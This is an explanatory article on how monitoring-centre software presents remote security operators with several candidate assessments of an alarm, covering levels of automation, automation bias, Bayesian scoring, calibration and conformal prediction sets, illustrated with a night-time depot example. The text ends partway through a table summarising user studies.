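# Decision support that shows remote operators several candidate assessments

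## What does it mean to show an operator several candidate assessments?

Monitoring centres use decision-support software to interpret data from cameras, microphones and other sensors for remote operators. A remote operator is someone who knows a scene only through sensors and a communication link and has to judge it or act on it. An assessment is a statement of what the sensor data probably show. Some systems give the operator a single assessment. Others give several for the same data and let the operator choose among them or reject them all. Each of these is a candidate assessment, and together they form a candidate list, which may be ordered or include probabilities.

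Suppose a fenced depot holds vehicles and copper cable, and nobody is on site at night. An operator in a monitoring centre thirty kilometres away monitors it along with many other sites, and a security firm keeps a patrol car in the area. At 02:40 a sensor on the north fence raises an alarm. The operator cannot check in person, and the cause could be an intruder, an authorised worker on a late job, an animal or a sensor fault. Work of this sort was already spreading in 1983, when the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* described how automation was creating more and more jobs that combine very high responsibility with very little to do.

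### From the sensor to the response

The fence sensor measures vibration all night. In detection, software raises an alarm when the signal exceeds a threshold. No person decides anything at that moment, but an engineer set the threshold earlier. A low threshold detects careful climbers but also causes many false alarms from wind. In assessment, software analyses the camera picture and the sound and produces one or more statements of what they probably show. The operator then makes her own judgment. She looks at the picture, checks whether anyone has booked work at the depot, and accepts the machine's assessment, rejects it or keeps looking. She also chooses the response, and can send the patrol, speak through a loudspeaker or close the alarm. If she sends the patrol, the guard at the gate makes a fresh judgment from what he sees there.

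In nuclear security, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats detection as a process that begins with sensing and ends only when somebody has assessed the cause of the alarm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the operators of nuclear sites to determine whether an alarm is genuine, because weather and other factors can set off the sensors. The NRC's *Assessment* explains that this step also gives the security force the number of intruders, their location and their weapons, details that the single word "intruder" on a screen does not provide.

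According to the IAEA guidance, wildlife, vegetation, rain, snow and wind can cause more nuisance alarms and also make alarms harder to assess. The depot's operator may therefore get the worst pictures on the nights with the most alarms. According to the same guidance, fences and locked doors slow an intruder down, but only the delay after detection helps the response. If the depot's inner door holds a thief for six minutes after the alarm and the patrol needs five to arrive, the operator has one minute to read whatever the software displays.

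"Person inside the fence" is an assessment, while "send a guard" is a recommendation. Getting from the first to the second requires facts that cameras don't supply, such as what a theft would cost. Suppose a theft would cost the depot 20,000 euros, and sending a guard costs 100 euros and would prevent it. Sending one is worth the money whenever the probability of an intruder is above 100/20,000, or 0.5 per cent. The operator may therefore be right to send a guard even if she believes the cause is most likely a worker. If the software displays only "send a guard", it has made this trade-off for her, using cost figures she may never have seen.

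### Three outputs for the same alarm

Suppose, for illustration, that the picture at 02:40 is blurred and the software gives these scores: authorised worker 48 per cent, animal 30 per cent, intruder 16 per cent and sensor fault 6 per cent. A system that reports one answer displays only "authorised worker".

A top-k list always shows the k readings that the model scores highest. With k set to two, the operator sees "authorised worker" and "animal" but not "intruder", which scored 16 per cent. A prediction set varies in length with the model's uncertainty. Its designers choose how often it should contain the correct reading, say in 90 per cent of cases. For the blurred picture, it might contain "authorised worker", "animal" and "intruder".

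The next night a worker walks past the same camera under a bright lamp, and the model gives "authorised worker" 97 per cent. The single answer looks the same as it did the night before. The top-2 list always has two entries, so it still includes a second candidate, which is now very unlikely. The prediction set has shrunk to one entry, "authorised worker".

| Output | Blurred picture | Clear picture | Nearest level of automation |
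|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | worker | worker | 4: suggests one |
| Top-k list, k = 2 | worker, animal | worker, animal | 3: narrows to a few |
| Prediction set, 90 per cent | worker, animal, intruder | worker | 3, then 4 |

Coverage is the share of cases in which the list includes the true reading. It describes many alarms, so it doesn't guarantee that the list for the 02:40 alarm contains the true one. High coverage can also hide the failure that the depot cares about. If one alarm in 200 comes from an intruder, a system could leave the intruder off the list every time and still reach 90 per cent coverage by listing the true reading for enough of the alarms caused by workers, foxes and faults.

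Showing probabilities beside the entries raises a different issue, calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the assessments turn out to be true. If the software is well calibrated, an intruder is present in about sixteen of every hundred alarms to which it gives a 16 per cent chance of one.

### Levels of automation

The levels in the table come from research on remote operation. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, especially the vehicles' sensors and manipulators, and proposed a scale of ten levels. Earlier schemes had listed the tasks that people do better and the tasks that machines do better, which led engineers to think about replacing one with the other, according to *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019). Many people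 also assumed that a system was either automated or not. The scale was meant to counter that assumption, according to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, although it was not meant to.

Later writers usually quote a restatement from 2000, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of decision or action alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At higher levels the computer acts, at first only with a person's approval, and at level 10 it decides everything by itself.

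A system that gives one answer is at level 4, and one that gives a top-k list is at level 3. A ranked list with an obvious favourite fits neither level very well. *Ways of Applying Artificial Intelligence in Software Engineering* (2018) uses a variant of the scale with a level for this case, in which the computer offers a restricted set of options and suggests one, but the person still makes the final decision. A prediction set has no fixed level because its size varies. It works like a single answer on a clear night, but on a foggy one, when the sensors pick up almost nothing, it may hold all four readings. The operator is then back at level 2, knowing little more than she did before the software ran.

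Short lists are common in mixed-initiative visual analytics, a neighbouring field in which a person and a software agent explore data together. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the scale to 36 such systems and found that the agent offers a few options in 20 of them. One system offered several design alternatives in one module and a single suggestion in another, so a product can operate at different levels in different modules.

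The scale doesn't fit the depot exactly, because it grades alternatives for decision and action, whereas a candidate list holds readings of the evidence. Critics of the scale dealt with this by dividing automation into four stages, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* lists as acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A candidate list belongs to the analysis stage. The depot's screen could show three candidate assessments above a single recommendation, "send a guard", which might be all that an operator in a hurry reads. That screen would be at level 3 for analysis and level 4 for the choice of action.

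*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* argues more broadly that a single scale makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. It proposes treating the two as separate dimensions and aiming for high levels of both. The depot offers modest support for this. An operator with one answer, a replay of the last thirty seconds and a camera she can steer has more control over the outcome than an operator with four candidates and a still picture.

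### Errors and the terms for them

In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The operator at the depot shows this bias by closing the alarm because the screen reads "animal", even though the picture shows something upright carrying a bag.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms of the resulting errors. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong machine assessment, as the operator does when she closes that alarm. In an omission error, a person misses an event because the machine did not report it. For example, a man climbs the south fence, no alarm sounds, and nobody looks at the south camera, although it shows him plainly. With a candidate list, one choice can involve both errors. If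 the list reads "worker, animal" and the cause is an intruder, an operator who picks "animal" follows a wrong assessment and also misses the possibility of an intruder because the machine left it out.

Overreliance means accepting machine assessments that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting ones that are right. An operator who has sent the patrol out for three foxes this week and then dismisses a fourth "intruder" alert that is real is underrelying. Kahn and colleagues also discuss harm from a bias against automation, so distrusting the system by default isn't safe either. Accepting a wrong assessment doesn't always show bias. If the picture was black and the work schedule listed a night job, it was reasonable to believe "authorised worker", even if it was false.

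To tell these errors apart, an investigator has to separate the cases where the machine was right from those where it was wrong, because an average over all cases hides the difference. In *Investigation of Error Rates When Controlling Multiple Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles*, Prabhala and Gallimore (2004) drew each task as a tree, marked each branch point as a decision by the automation or the user, and separated the machine's correct identifications from its mistakes. Twelve volunteers supervised three simulated aircraft and sorted friendly targets from enemy ones. In the condition where the automation was always on and right half the time, they identified 86.11 per cent of targets correctly when the machine was right and 85.18 per cent when it was wrong. Without the automation, they identified 89.74 per cent correctly. The researchers suspected that the volunteers trusted the machine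 too much, but the results give little support for this, at least in this condition, because people who always followed the machine would have done far worse when it was wrong. The level of automation alone does not show whether people will trust a machine too much either, since *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that studies of level 4 systems disagreed on whether domain experts showed automation bias.

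How much trust an alarm deserves depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common an event is before anyone considers the evidence about the particular case. Suppose that 10,000 things move near the depot's fence in a year and ten of them are intruders, a base rate of one in 1,000. The software labels nine of the ten "intruder". It also gives that label to 2 per cent of the other 9,990 movements, which makes about 200 false alarms. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, here 9 out of 209, or about 4 per cent. In general, with base rate *b*, a detection rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

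PPV = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Halving the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent raises the share of alarms that are real to only about 8 per cent, because intruders are so rare. An operator who dismissed all 209 alarms without looking would be right 96 per cent of the time but would miss all nine intruders.

### Why offer a list, and why hesitate

A candidate list is meant to keep alternatives in view. An operator who sees only "authorised worker" has to think of an intruder on her own, in the middle of the night and perhaps after a dozen harmless alarms. If the screen also shows "intruder" at 16 per cent, she has a reason to look for a tool in the figure's hand or ring the worker who is supposed to be there. Sending the patrol can make sense even when the probability of an intruder is 0.5 per cent, so the lower-ranked candidates may matter more to her decision than the top one. If the list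 is a prediction set, its length is also informative, because a long set means the sensor data have ruled out few possibilities.

Three candidate assessments take longer to check than one, so an operator with a minute to spare spends part of it reading the list when she could be watching the picture. The extra effort may matter too. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when the correction took extra work. A list can also mislead. A far-fetched entry gains some credibility from appearing next to a sound one, and a missing entry is hard to notice. An operator who carefully weighs "worker" against "animal" may feel that she has considered the alternatives, even though the list left out "intruder".

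## How does sensor data become a list of candidate assessments?

Some of the first software for remote guards combined readings from many sensors into a single figure instead of a list of candidate assessments. US Navy researchers took this approach with ROBART, a series of sentry robots they developed in the 1980s and 1990s. Everett's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *A Microprocessor Controlled Autonomous Sentry Robot* (1982), presented an early prototype. A later machine, ROBART II, served as a testbed at the Naval Ocean Systems Center. Its developers wanted it to detect intruders reliably and to distinguish real alarms from nuisance alarms, as Alderson, Priebe and colleagues wrote in *Intelligent Security Assessment for a Mobile Sentry Robot* (1988).

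### One figure from 82 sensors

*Intelligent Security Assessment for a Mobile Robot* (Smurlo and Everett, 1992) describes a system in which several robots would patrol different parts of a large building and report to one operator. Each robot combined 82 sensors of five types: 48 infrared sensors that respond to body heat, 24 sonar units, six microwave motion detectors, three microphones and a video motion detector. The software divided the robot's surroundings into 24 wedges of 15 degrees and gave each sensor a starting weight based on its reliability. The infrared sensors counted for more because they rarely caused nuisance alarms indoors. Microwaves bounce off walls, and one person could set off several detectors at once, so the direction they indicated counted for less.

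The software then adjusted the weights, using a record of the last five minutes or so. If neighbouring sensors had fired one after another, as they would when somebody walks past, it raised the weight of the active one. It also raised the weights when two types of sensor picked up something in the same wedge:

new weight = old weight + *K* × (weight from one type + weight from the other type),

where *K* is a constant that the designers chose. It added up the weights in each wedge, took the highest total and added a bonus for recent activity. The result was a threat score on a scale of 0 to 100. If the score passed a threshold, the operator received an alarm and saw a line on a map pointing towards the disturbance. In the version that Everett and Bianchini (1987) describe in *ROBART II*, the threshold itself changed with the time of day, the surroundings and the sensors in use, and the screen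 laid the score and the threshold over live video.

Smurlo and Everett call the result the probability of an intruder, but it is closer to a points total. They chose the weights so that certain combinations would set off an alarm, such as infrared sensors firing in sequence together with any active microwave detector. A score of 80 therefore does not necessarily mean that an intruder is present in 80 cases out of 100. They report 99 per cent detection and no nuisance alarms, but only for a single robot.

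A working warehouse was a harder setting for the Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS), which *toughest drone defended* (2005) calls the production version of ROBART. Its console could control up to 32 robots. The Navy's engineers tried it out at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama from March to October 1998, and *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot*, by Laird, Everett and colleagues, describes the problems. The guards couldn't tell from the map display where the building stood, so they asked for the neighbouring buildings and a north arrow. After several months of reliable service, a robot's sensor unit began to report intruders "with a high degree of certainty" when nobody was there. Dust from worn electrical brushes had fallen onto a circuit board and was causing short circuits. A system that scores only the likelihood of an intruder can't list a sensor fault as another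 explanation, so a broken sensor can look exactly like a definite intruder.

### Weighing four causes at the depot

To produce a candidate list, software has to score several causes against the same evidence. Bayes' rule does this in a principled way. It starts from the base rate of each cause, which statisticians call the prior, and multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of seeing this evidence if that cause were the true one. Dividing by the total for all the causes makes the results add up to 100 per cent:

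*P*(cause | evidence) = *P*(cause) × *P*(evidence | cause) / (sum of the same product over all causes).

Suppose that 2 per cent of the alarms at the depot's fence come from intruders, 28 per cent from workers, 50 per cent from animals and 20 per cent from sensor faults. Tonight the thermal camera picks up a warm, person-sized shape, and the gate's badge reader has no record of anyone entering. The table gives an invented but plausible likelihood for each clue.

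| Cause | Prior | Warm, person-sized shape | No badge used | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.0171 | 18% |
| Worker | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0252 | 26% |
| Animal | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.0450 | 47% |
| Sensor fault | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.0090 | 9% |

The products add up to 0.0963, and each result is a product divided by that sum. With the thermal camera alone, "worker" would be the most likely assessment, at 76 per cent. Adding the badge clue lowers it to 26 per cent, because workers at this depot nearly always use their badges. The two clues together make an intruder about nine times as likely as before. "Animal" is still the most likely assessment, because animals cause half of all the alarms and a deer is occasionally the size of a person.

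Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the clues are independent once the cause is fixed. If the cause is an animal, for example, the thermal picture must carry no further information about the badge reader. This assumption is reasonable for a camera and a gate, but not for two thermal cameras on the same pole, because whatever makes a deer look like a man on one will probably do the same on the other. If the software counted the second camera as separate evidence, with the same likelihoods, "intruder" would rise from 18 to 36 per cent and "animal" would fall from 47 to 10, although the operator would have learned almost nothing from the second camera.

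The likelihoods are often guesses, particularly for rare causes. The table gives a one in twenty chance that a faulty sensor produces a reading like a warm person's, but at Anniston a fault repeatedly produced convincing intruders. If the figure at the depot were 0.5 instead of 0.05, "sensor fault" would lead with 51 per cent and "intruder" would drop to 10 per cent. The calculation also divides the full 100 per cent among the four listed causes, so a child who has climbed in to fetch a ball has to appear as one of them.

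A system that gives one answer would display "animal" for this alarm and would be wrong more often than right. The operator's decision depends on the other entries. Suppose the depot has less to steal than before and the patrol has further to drive, so that a theft would cost 10,000 euros and a guard visit costs 200. The visit is then worth paying for once the probability of an intruder passes 200/10,000, or 2 per cent. At 18 per cent, the expected loss is nearly 1,800 euros, about nine times the price of the visit. If the guard arrives in time on only half of visits, the threshold rises to 4 per cent.

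### When does 18 per cent mean 18 per cent?

This comparison with the cost works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) illustrates calibration with rain forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70 to 80 per cent chance of rain on each of 50 days, it should rain on about 38 of them.

The depot could do the same with all the alarms that the software gave about an 18 per cent chance of being an intruder. This would take time, because even with a well-calibrated system, 100 such alarms would include 18 intruders on average but could easily include anywhere from about 10 to 26 by chance. Somebody would also have to find out what caused each alarm, including the ones that the operator closed remotely.

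Developers can correct badly calibrated scores without retraining the model. The simplest way is to replace a score with the observed frequency. If only 8 per cent of the alarms with an 18 per cent score involved an intruder, the screen shows 8. This requires many past cases at every score level. A second method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single constant before turning them into probabilities. Developers fit the constant on cases left out of training. With a constant of two, the depot's figures would flatten to about 22 per cent for "intruder", 27 for "worker", 36 for "animal" and 16 for "sensor fault". The order stays the same, so the method helps with overconfidence but can't correct a model that ranks the causes wrongly.

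Good calibration doesn't make a system useful either. Software that gave every alarm a 2 per cent chance of an intruder would be perfectly calibrated at this depot, but it wouldn't help the operator work out which alarms were more likely to be real.

### Choosing how long the list should be

Four candidates fit on a screen, but a system with forty has to cut the list somewhere. Conformal prediction does this by building a prediction set. Gammerman, Vovk and their research group developed it in the 1990s, according to Bellotti and Zhao, and it works with any model that scores candidates. The common version, split conformal prediction, keeps some past cases aside to set the threshold. For the depot, with an error rate of 10 per cent, it would go like this:

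1. The developers train the model and then leave it alone.
2. They gather past alarms that the model hasn't trained on and whose causes they know. Let there be 99.
3. For each one, they subtract the probability that the model gave to the true cause from 1. If the cause was a fox and the model gave "animal" 0.47, the score is 0.53. A high score means that the model did badly.
4. They sort the scores and go to position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of cases and *α* the error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
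5. When a new alarm comes in, the software works out the same score for every candidate and lists those that score 0.85 or less. A candidate therefore needs a probability of at least 0.15.

Tonight's list has three entries: "animal" at 47 per cent, "worker" at 26 and "intruder" at 18. It leaves out "sensor fault", at 9 per cent.

Step 4 works because of where the new alarm's score for its true cause, which nobody knows yet, would rank among the 99 old scores. If the new alarm arose in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the cases would make no difference. The score therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being in the first 90, in which case the true cause is on the list. If no two scores are equal, coverage also has an upper limit, which *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal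 Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) gives as 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1). With 99 cases, that is 91 per cent.

Those figures are averages over all the sets of 99 cases the developers might have collected. For any one set, the true coverage is typically within about three percentage points of 90%, and a larger set would narrow that range.

According to *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026), the coverage guarantee holds even if the model is wrong about how the data arise, but it does not by itself keep the lists short. A poor model produces long lists. If the developers required 100 per cent coverage, the software would list every candidate every time.

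However, the threshold does not account for the cost of a mistake. At this depot, a guard visit pays for itself once the chance of an intruder passes 2 per cent, but the software lists only candidates with at least a 15 per cent chance. If an alarm had a 10 per cent chance of being an intruder, the list would omit "intruder", although a visit would be worth five times its cost. Showing "intruder" whenever a visit is worthwhile requires a separate rule, such as always listing it above 2 per cent, and this rule depends on good calibration.

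### Why a list can miss the rare cause

The 90 per cent is also an average over every kind of alarm, which is why a system can meet it and still leave out every intruder. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, write it as a weighted sum:

average coverage = sum over all causes of (share of cases × coverage for that cause).

When intruders cause 2 per cent of the depot's alarms, such a system could reach 98 per cent (0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0). *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly points out that a method can reach 90 per cent by covering all familiar cases while failing on unfamiliar ones.

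This happens with real data. Ding and colleagues ran tests on photographs of 1,081 plant species, many with only a handful of pictures. At a coverage target of 90 per cent, the ordinary method produced short lists, averaging 1.57 species. But for 421 of the species, the list contained the right name no more than half the time. Bellotti and Zhao found the same pattern in groups of people. In their experiments on income data and pictures of skin lesions, overall coverage was close to the target, but coverage for two minority groups was far below it.

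The direct remedy is to give each cause its own threshold. The developers score the past alarms that intruders caused, as before, and use only those scores to set the threshold for "intruder". They repeat this for workers, animals and faults. Each cause then has 90 per cent coverage, so the average does too.

The formula gives the minimum number of examples the method needs of the rare cause. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the minimum is nine. With nine past intruders, the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the threshold is the highest of the nine scores. With eight, the position is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to nine, and there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite, and the software has to put "intruder" on every list. The minimum rises to 19 examples at an error rate of 5 per cent and 99 at 1 per cent. If intruders cause 2 per cent of alarms, the depot would on average go through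 450 alarms to collect nine examples, and it couldn't use the same nine to train the model.

Even with nine intruders, the threshold depends entirely on the one the model recognised least. If the model gave "intruder" a probability of only 4 per cent in that case, the list will include "intruder" whenever its probability is at least 4 per cent. That may well be the right policy for a depot, but the operator will often see "intruder" on the list, usually when there is none. The drawback was much greater in the plant data, where separate thresholds left no species with coverage below 50 per cent but increased the average list to 780 names, too many to help someone identify a plant.

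Ding and colleagues propose two compromises. One divides each candidate's probability by its base rate before applying a single threshold. The ratio measures how far the evidence has raised a cause's probability above its base rate. For tonight's alarm, "intruder" would get 18/2, or about 9, "worker" and "animal" would each get about 0.9, and "sensor fault" about 0.5, so the rare cause moves from third place to first. On the plants, the adjustment lengthened the average list only from 1.57 to 2.57 names and cut the number of badly covered species from 421 to 180. Developers can also give extra weight to the causes that matter most, as Ding and colleagues did for threatened species.

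The other method sets each threshold between the ordinary one and the separate one. Moving 1 per cent of the way from the separate threshold to the ordinary one shrank the average list from 780 names to 7.6. The method guarantees only 80 per cent coverage when the target is 90, but coverage in the tests stayed close to the target.

A depot could avoid some of the trouble by using only two labels, "intruder" and "no intruder", and calibrating each separately. *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift* (2025) describes this two-class version, in which coverage of both classes also ensures average coverage. The developers would still need their nine examples of intruders, and the labels would no longer distinguish a worker from a fox, which the operator may want to know before she uses the loudspeaker.

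Separate thresholds help only with groups that the developers identified in advance. A system with good coverage for intruders overall might still miss most of those who come in fog. The developers could also split the alarms by weather, but each split leaves fewer cases for calibrating each threshold. Bellotti and Zhao point out that, in general, a finite number of cases is not enough to achieve coverage for every possible situation.

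### When conditions change

The depot's developers calibrated their system on last summer's alarms. By January, snow covers the ground, the workers wear thick coats that hide their body heat, and the north fence has a new camera. Alarms now arise differently, so the guarantee no longer holds. Thieves can also change the pattern of alarms by learning which approach failed last time and trying another.

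In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) took three families of models that match pictures to written descriptions and calibrated them for 90 per cent coverage on ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories. Coverage fell to between 87 and 89 per cent on a new collection of photographs. On sketches of the same things it averaged about 86 per cent, but between 10 and 12 per cent of the categories had coverage below 70 per cent, and in the worst category the list never contained the right answer.

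Setting a separate threshold for each category improved the weakest categories on photographs but did not help on sketches. The thresholds that suited photographs had little relation to those the sketches needed, and coverage of the worst category stayed at zero. The researchers also could not use the models' performance on photographs to predict which categories would fail. Demanding 99.9 per cent coverage from one model raised coverage of its worst category to only 31 per cent, and its lists averaged 453 of the 1,000 names. Larger models were more accurate but left about as many categories badly covered.

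Labelled examples from the new conditions worked best, raising coverage in the worst category to 75 per cent. Fifteen examples per category raised it to only about 53 per cent, and with five or fewer the method listed every category. An option that takes less work is to use only the lists with five or fewer entries and set the other sketches aside. This kept between 47 and 74 per cent of the sketches, depending on the model, with coverage of 88 to 90 per cent. At a depot, however, the alarms set aside would be the ones for which the operator most needs help.

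Sharma and Dutta did not test security footage, and a sketch probably differs from a photograph more than a January night differs from a July one, so their figures don't predict how far coverage would fall at a fence. But the figures show that a respectable average is poor evidence of coverage for any one category, such as "intruder".

A monitoring centre can at least watch for the problem. According to Bellotti and Zhao, if the true cause appears on the list less often than the guaranteed rate, the new cases must differ from the calibration cases, and it may be time to rebuild the model. If coverage fell from 90 to 80 per cent, 100 alarms with known causes would include about 20 misses instead of ten, a fairly clear difference. If coverage fell only for intruders, the fall could be seen only in the intruder alarms, which make up about two of those 100.

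### Following movement over time

Sensors keep reporting after an alarm, and a later reading can change the meaning of an earlier one. ROBART II used this in a simple way, with a rule about neighbouring sensors firing in sequence. Multiple-hypothesis tracking, a technique from radar, uses it more thoroughly by keeping several explanations of the whole sequence at once.

A thermal camera might detect a warm shape at the north fence at 02:40, then one shape beside the copper store and another at the gate a minute later. Perhaps the person at the fence has walked to the store and a worker has just arrived at the gate. Or perhaps the person at the fence has left through the gate and someone else was at the store all along. One of the shapes might also be a false detection. The software gives each explanation a probability based on how fast people walk, how often the sensors miss someone and how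 often they report things that aren't there. If the person at the gate then uses a badge, the software raises the probability of the first explanation and lowers that of the second.

When the software is following two people, each new detection has at least four explanations: it may be either of them, a newcomer or a false detection. After ten detections there are more than a million combinations, so the software has to discard the unlikely ones and merge those that hardly differ. It can't easily recover a discarded combination if later evidence supports it. The software can then show the operator the remaining combinations as a list of short histories, such as "one person, moved from fence to store" and "two people".

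### Candidates from models that describe scenes in words

Older systems could recognise only the causes their developers had trained them on. With the models that Sharma and Dutta tested, a developer writes the candidates as phrases, such as "a person climbing a fence" or "a fox beside a fence", and the model scores how well each phrase fits the picture. A developer can add a candidate in a minute, but the list can contain only what somebody thought to write down.

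The scores also don't always behave like probabilities. SigLIP, one of the three families, scores each phrase separately, so its scores don't add up to 100 per cent. When Sharma and Dutta used these scores in a method that adds up probabilities, the lists for ordinary photographs averaged 568 of the 1,000 categories. Rescaling the scores to add up to 100 per cent reduced the average to about five. Lists from CLIP, another family, had to be two to three times as long as those from the other families to reach similar coverage.

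Another way to get scores, for models that write free text, is to ask the same question many times. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, drew 20 answers to each question from a language model and used the frequency of each answer in place of a probability. If the depot's model answered "animal" 11 times, "worker" five times and "intruder" four times, the scores would be 55, 25 and 20 per cent. A conformal threshold then turns these scores into a list. This works even when the supplier doesn't reveal the model's internal probabilities.

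In tests with six language models, the average error rate stayed within the chosen limit. The frequencies separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the internal probabilities did, but neither did so very well. On one large set of exam questions, the two methods averaged 0.67 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were small by today's standards, and the questions were multiple-choice and text-only. A model describing a scene in its own words might write "a man by the fence" and "someone standing at the perimeter", and other software would then have to decide whether these are the same candidate.

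This method can also miss rare readings. If the model would answer "intruder" 5 per cent of the time, the chance that none of 20 answers includes it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, and no threshold can then recover it. Generating more answers reduces the risk but takes more time, and it doesn't help if the model has misread the picture, because every answer then starts from the same mistake.

The guarantee can fail even when the depot, the cameras and the weather stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) calibrated language models and then varied their temperature, which controls how much the answers differ from one another, and their quantisation, the precision with which the computer stores the model's numbers. Across eight models and 12 configurations, tests that kept these settings fixed could substantially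 overstate the coverage in use, although the effect differed a good deal between models. A supplier that compresses a model to run on cheaper hardware therefore has to calibrate it again, even if nobody has retrained it.

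## Do people judge more accurately with several candidates than with one?

An operator can be shown a prediction set that contains the true cause of an alarm and still pick the wrong entry. In several large online trials, prediction sets usually made people more accurate than they were without help, but the advantage over a single answer was small. In one trial with 600 people, participants labelled 63 per cent of images correctly when shown one answer and 66 per cent when shown a prediction set.

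The participants were members of the public recruited through a website, and they sorted photographs, sentences and voice recordings instead of alarms. The researchers also used older image and language models, and newer ones perform better. The effects could be larger or smaller for trained operators with a current system.

### Prediction sets against lists of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave each of 450 people one of three tasks. Some named everyday objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds. Others chose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to, such as an athlete or a company. On each task, one group worked without help, another saw the model's top three answers and a third saw a prediction set. The two kinds of list included the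 correct answer about equally often, and participants knew how often. They didn't see the model's scores or its ranking, and they could choose a label that wasn't on the list.

People with prediction sets were more accurate than people with top-3 lists on all three tasks, with effect sizes of 0.5 for objects, 0.4 for emotions and 0.7 for names. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, effects of 0.4 to 0.7 mean that a random person with a set would score higher than a random person with a top-3 list about 61 to 69 per cent of the time. On the emotions task, average accuracy was 59.1 per cent with sets and 55.4 per cent with top-3 lists. People with top-3 lists did reliably better than people without help on the emotions and names tasks, but not on the objects task.

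Speed did not improve consistently. Prediction sets clearly saved time on the names task, but on the emotions task people without help were fastest. A list takes time to read, which can cancel out the time it saves by narrowing the choice.

The prediction sets were shorter on average than the top-3 lists, and their length showed how uncertain the model was. The main trial couldn't separate the effects of these two differences. In a follow-up, 50 new people did the emotions task with longer sets, which averaged 2.77 entries instead of 2.49, and accuracy fell to 56.9 per cent. People did about as well as before at any given length. The main change was that fewer sets had a single entry, and people were most accurate with those. Much of the advantage over top-3 lists may therefore come from the cases in which a prediction set gives only one answer.

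The table gives the model's own accuracy and how often people chose an answer from each kind of list.

| Task | Model's first answer correct | Average length of set | Stated coverage | Chose from top-3 list | Chose from set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94% | 97% | 95% |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets may give people a better sense of when to trust a list, because people chose from them at a rate close to the stated coverage. The evidence for this is weak. The top-3 lists for emotions contained the right answer 94.4 per cent of the time, so the people who chose from them 94 per cent of the time were not relying on them too much. A matching rate also doesn't show that people left the list at the right moments. If an operator at the depot handles 100 alarms, and the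 true cause is missing from ten of the lists, she could go outside the list ten times but always for the wrong alarms. She would then make 20 mistakes even though her rate matched the coverage.

On emotions and names, the model's first answer was right more often than the people it was helping, so accepting it every time would have produced more correct labels. On objects, people beat the model even without help, and the effect of its lists varied by object. Where the model was poor, as with bandages and batteries, its lists tended to make people less accurate than they were alone. With backpacks and candles, people using the lists sometimes beat both the model and people without help.

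Moving from a model that was right 61.1 per cent of the time to the one that was right 83.3 per cent of the time helped people with prediction sets much more than people with top-3 lists. The better model produced more single-entry sets, while the top-3 lists stayed the same length. With current models, more of the sets would probably have one entry, and an operator would see several candidates mainly in difficult cases.

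### One answer, ten answers or a set

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, had 600 participants each label 16 photographs from a choice of 1,000 labels. A quarter had no help, a quarter saw the model's first answer, a quarter saw its top ten and a quarter saw a prediction set with a 95 per cent coverage target. All of them could search the full set of labels for a better answer. To study difficult cases, the researchers added heavy blur, frost or snow to 12 of each person's 16 photographs, making them closer to images from a camera on a bad night than the pictures in most such trials.

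The researchers called an image easy if the model gave the correct label a probability of at least about 49 per cent, and hard otherwise. They then divided each group into images with shorter and longer prediction sets. On easy degraded images, a single answer worked best. People were right 89.6 per cent of the time with one answer, 85.7 per cent with ten and 79.5 per cent with a set. On hard degraded images the order changed:

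| Hard, degraded images | No help | One answer | Ten answers | Prediction set |
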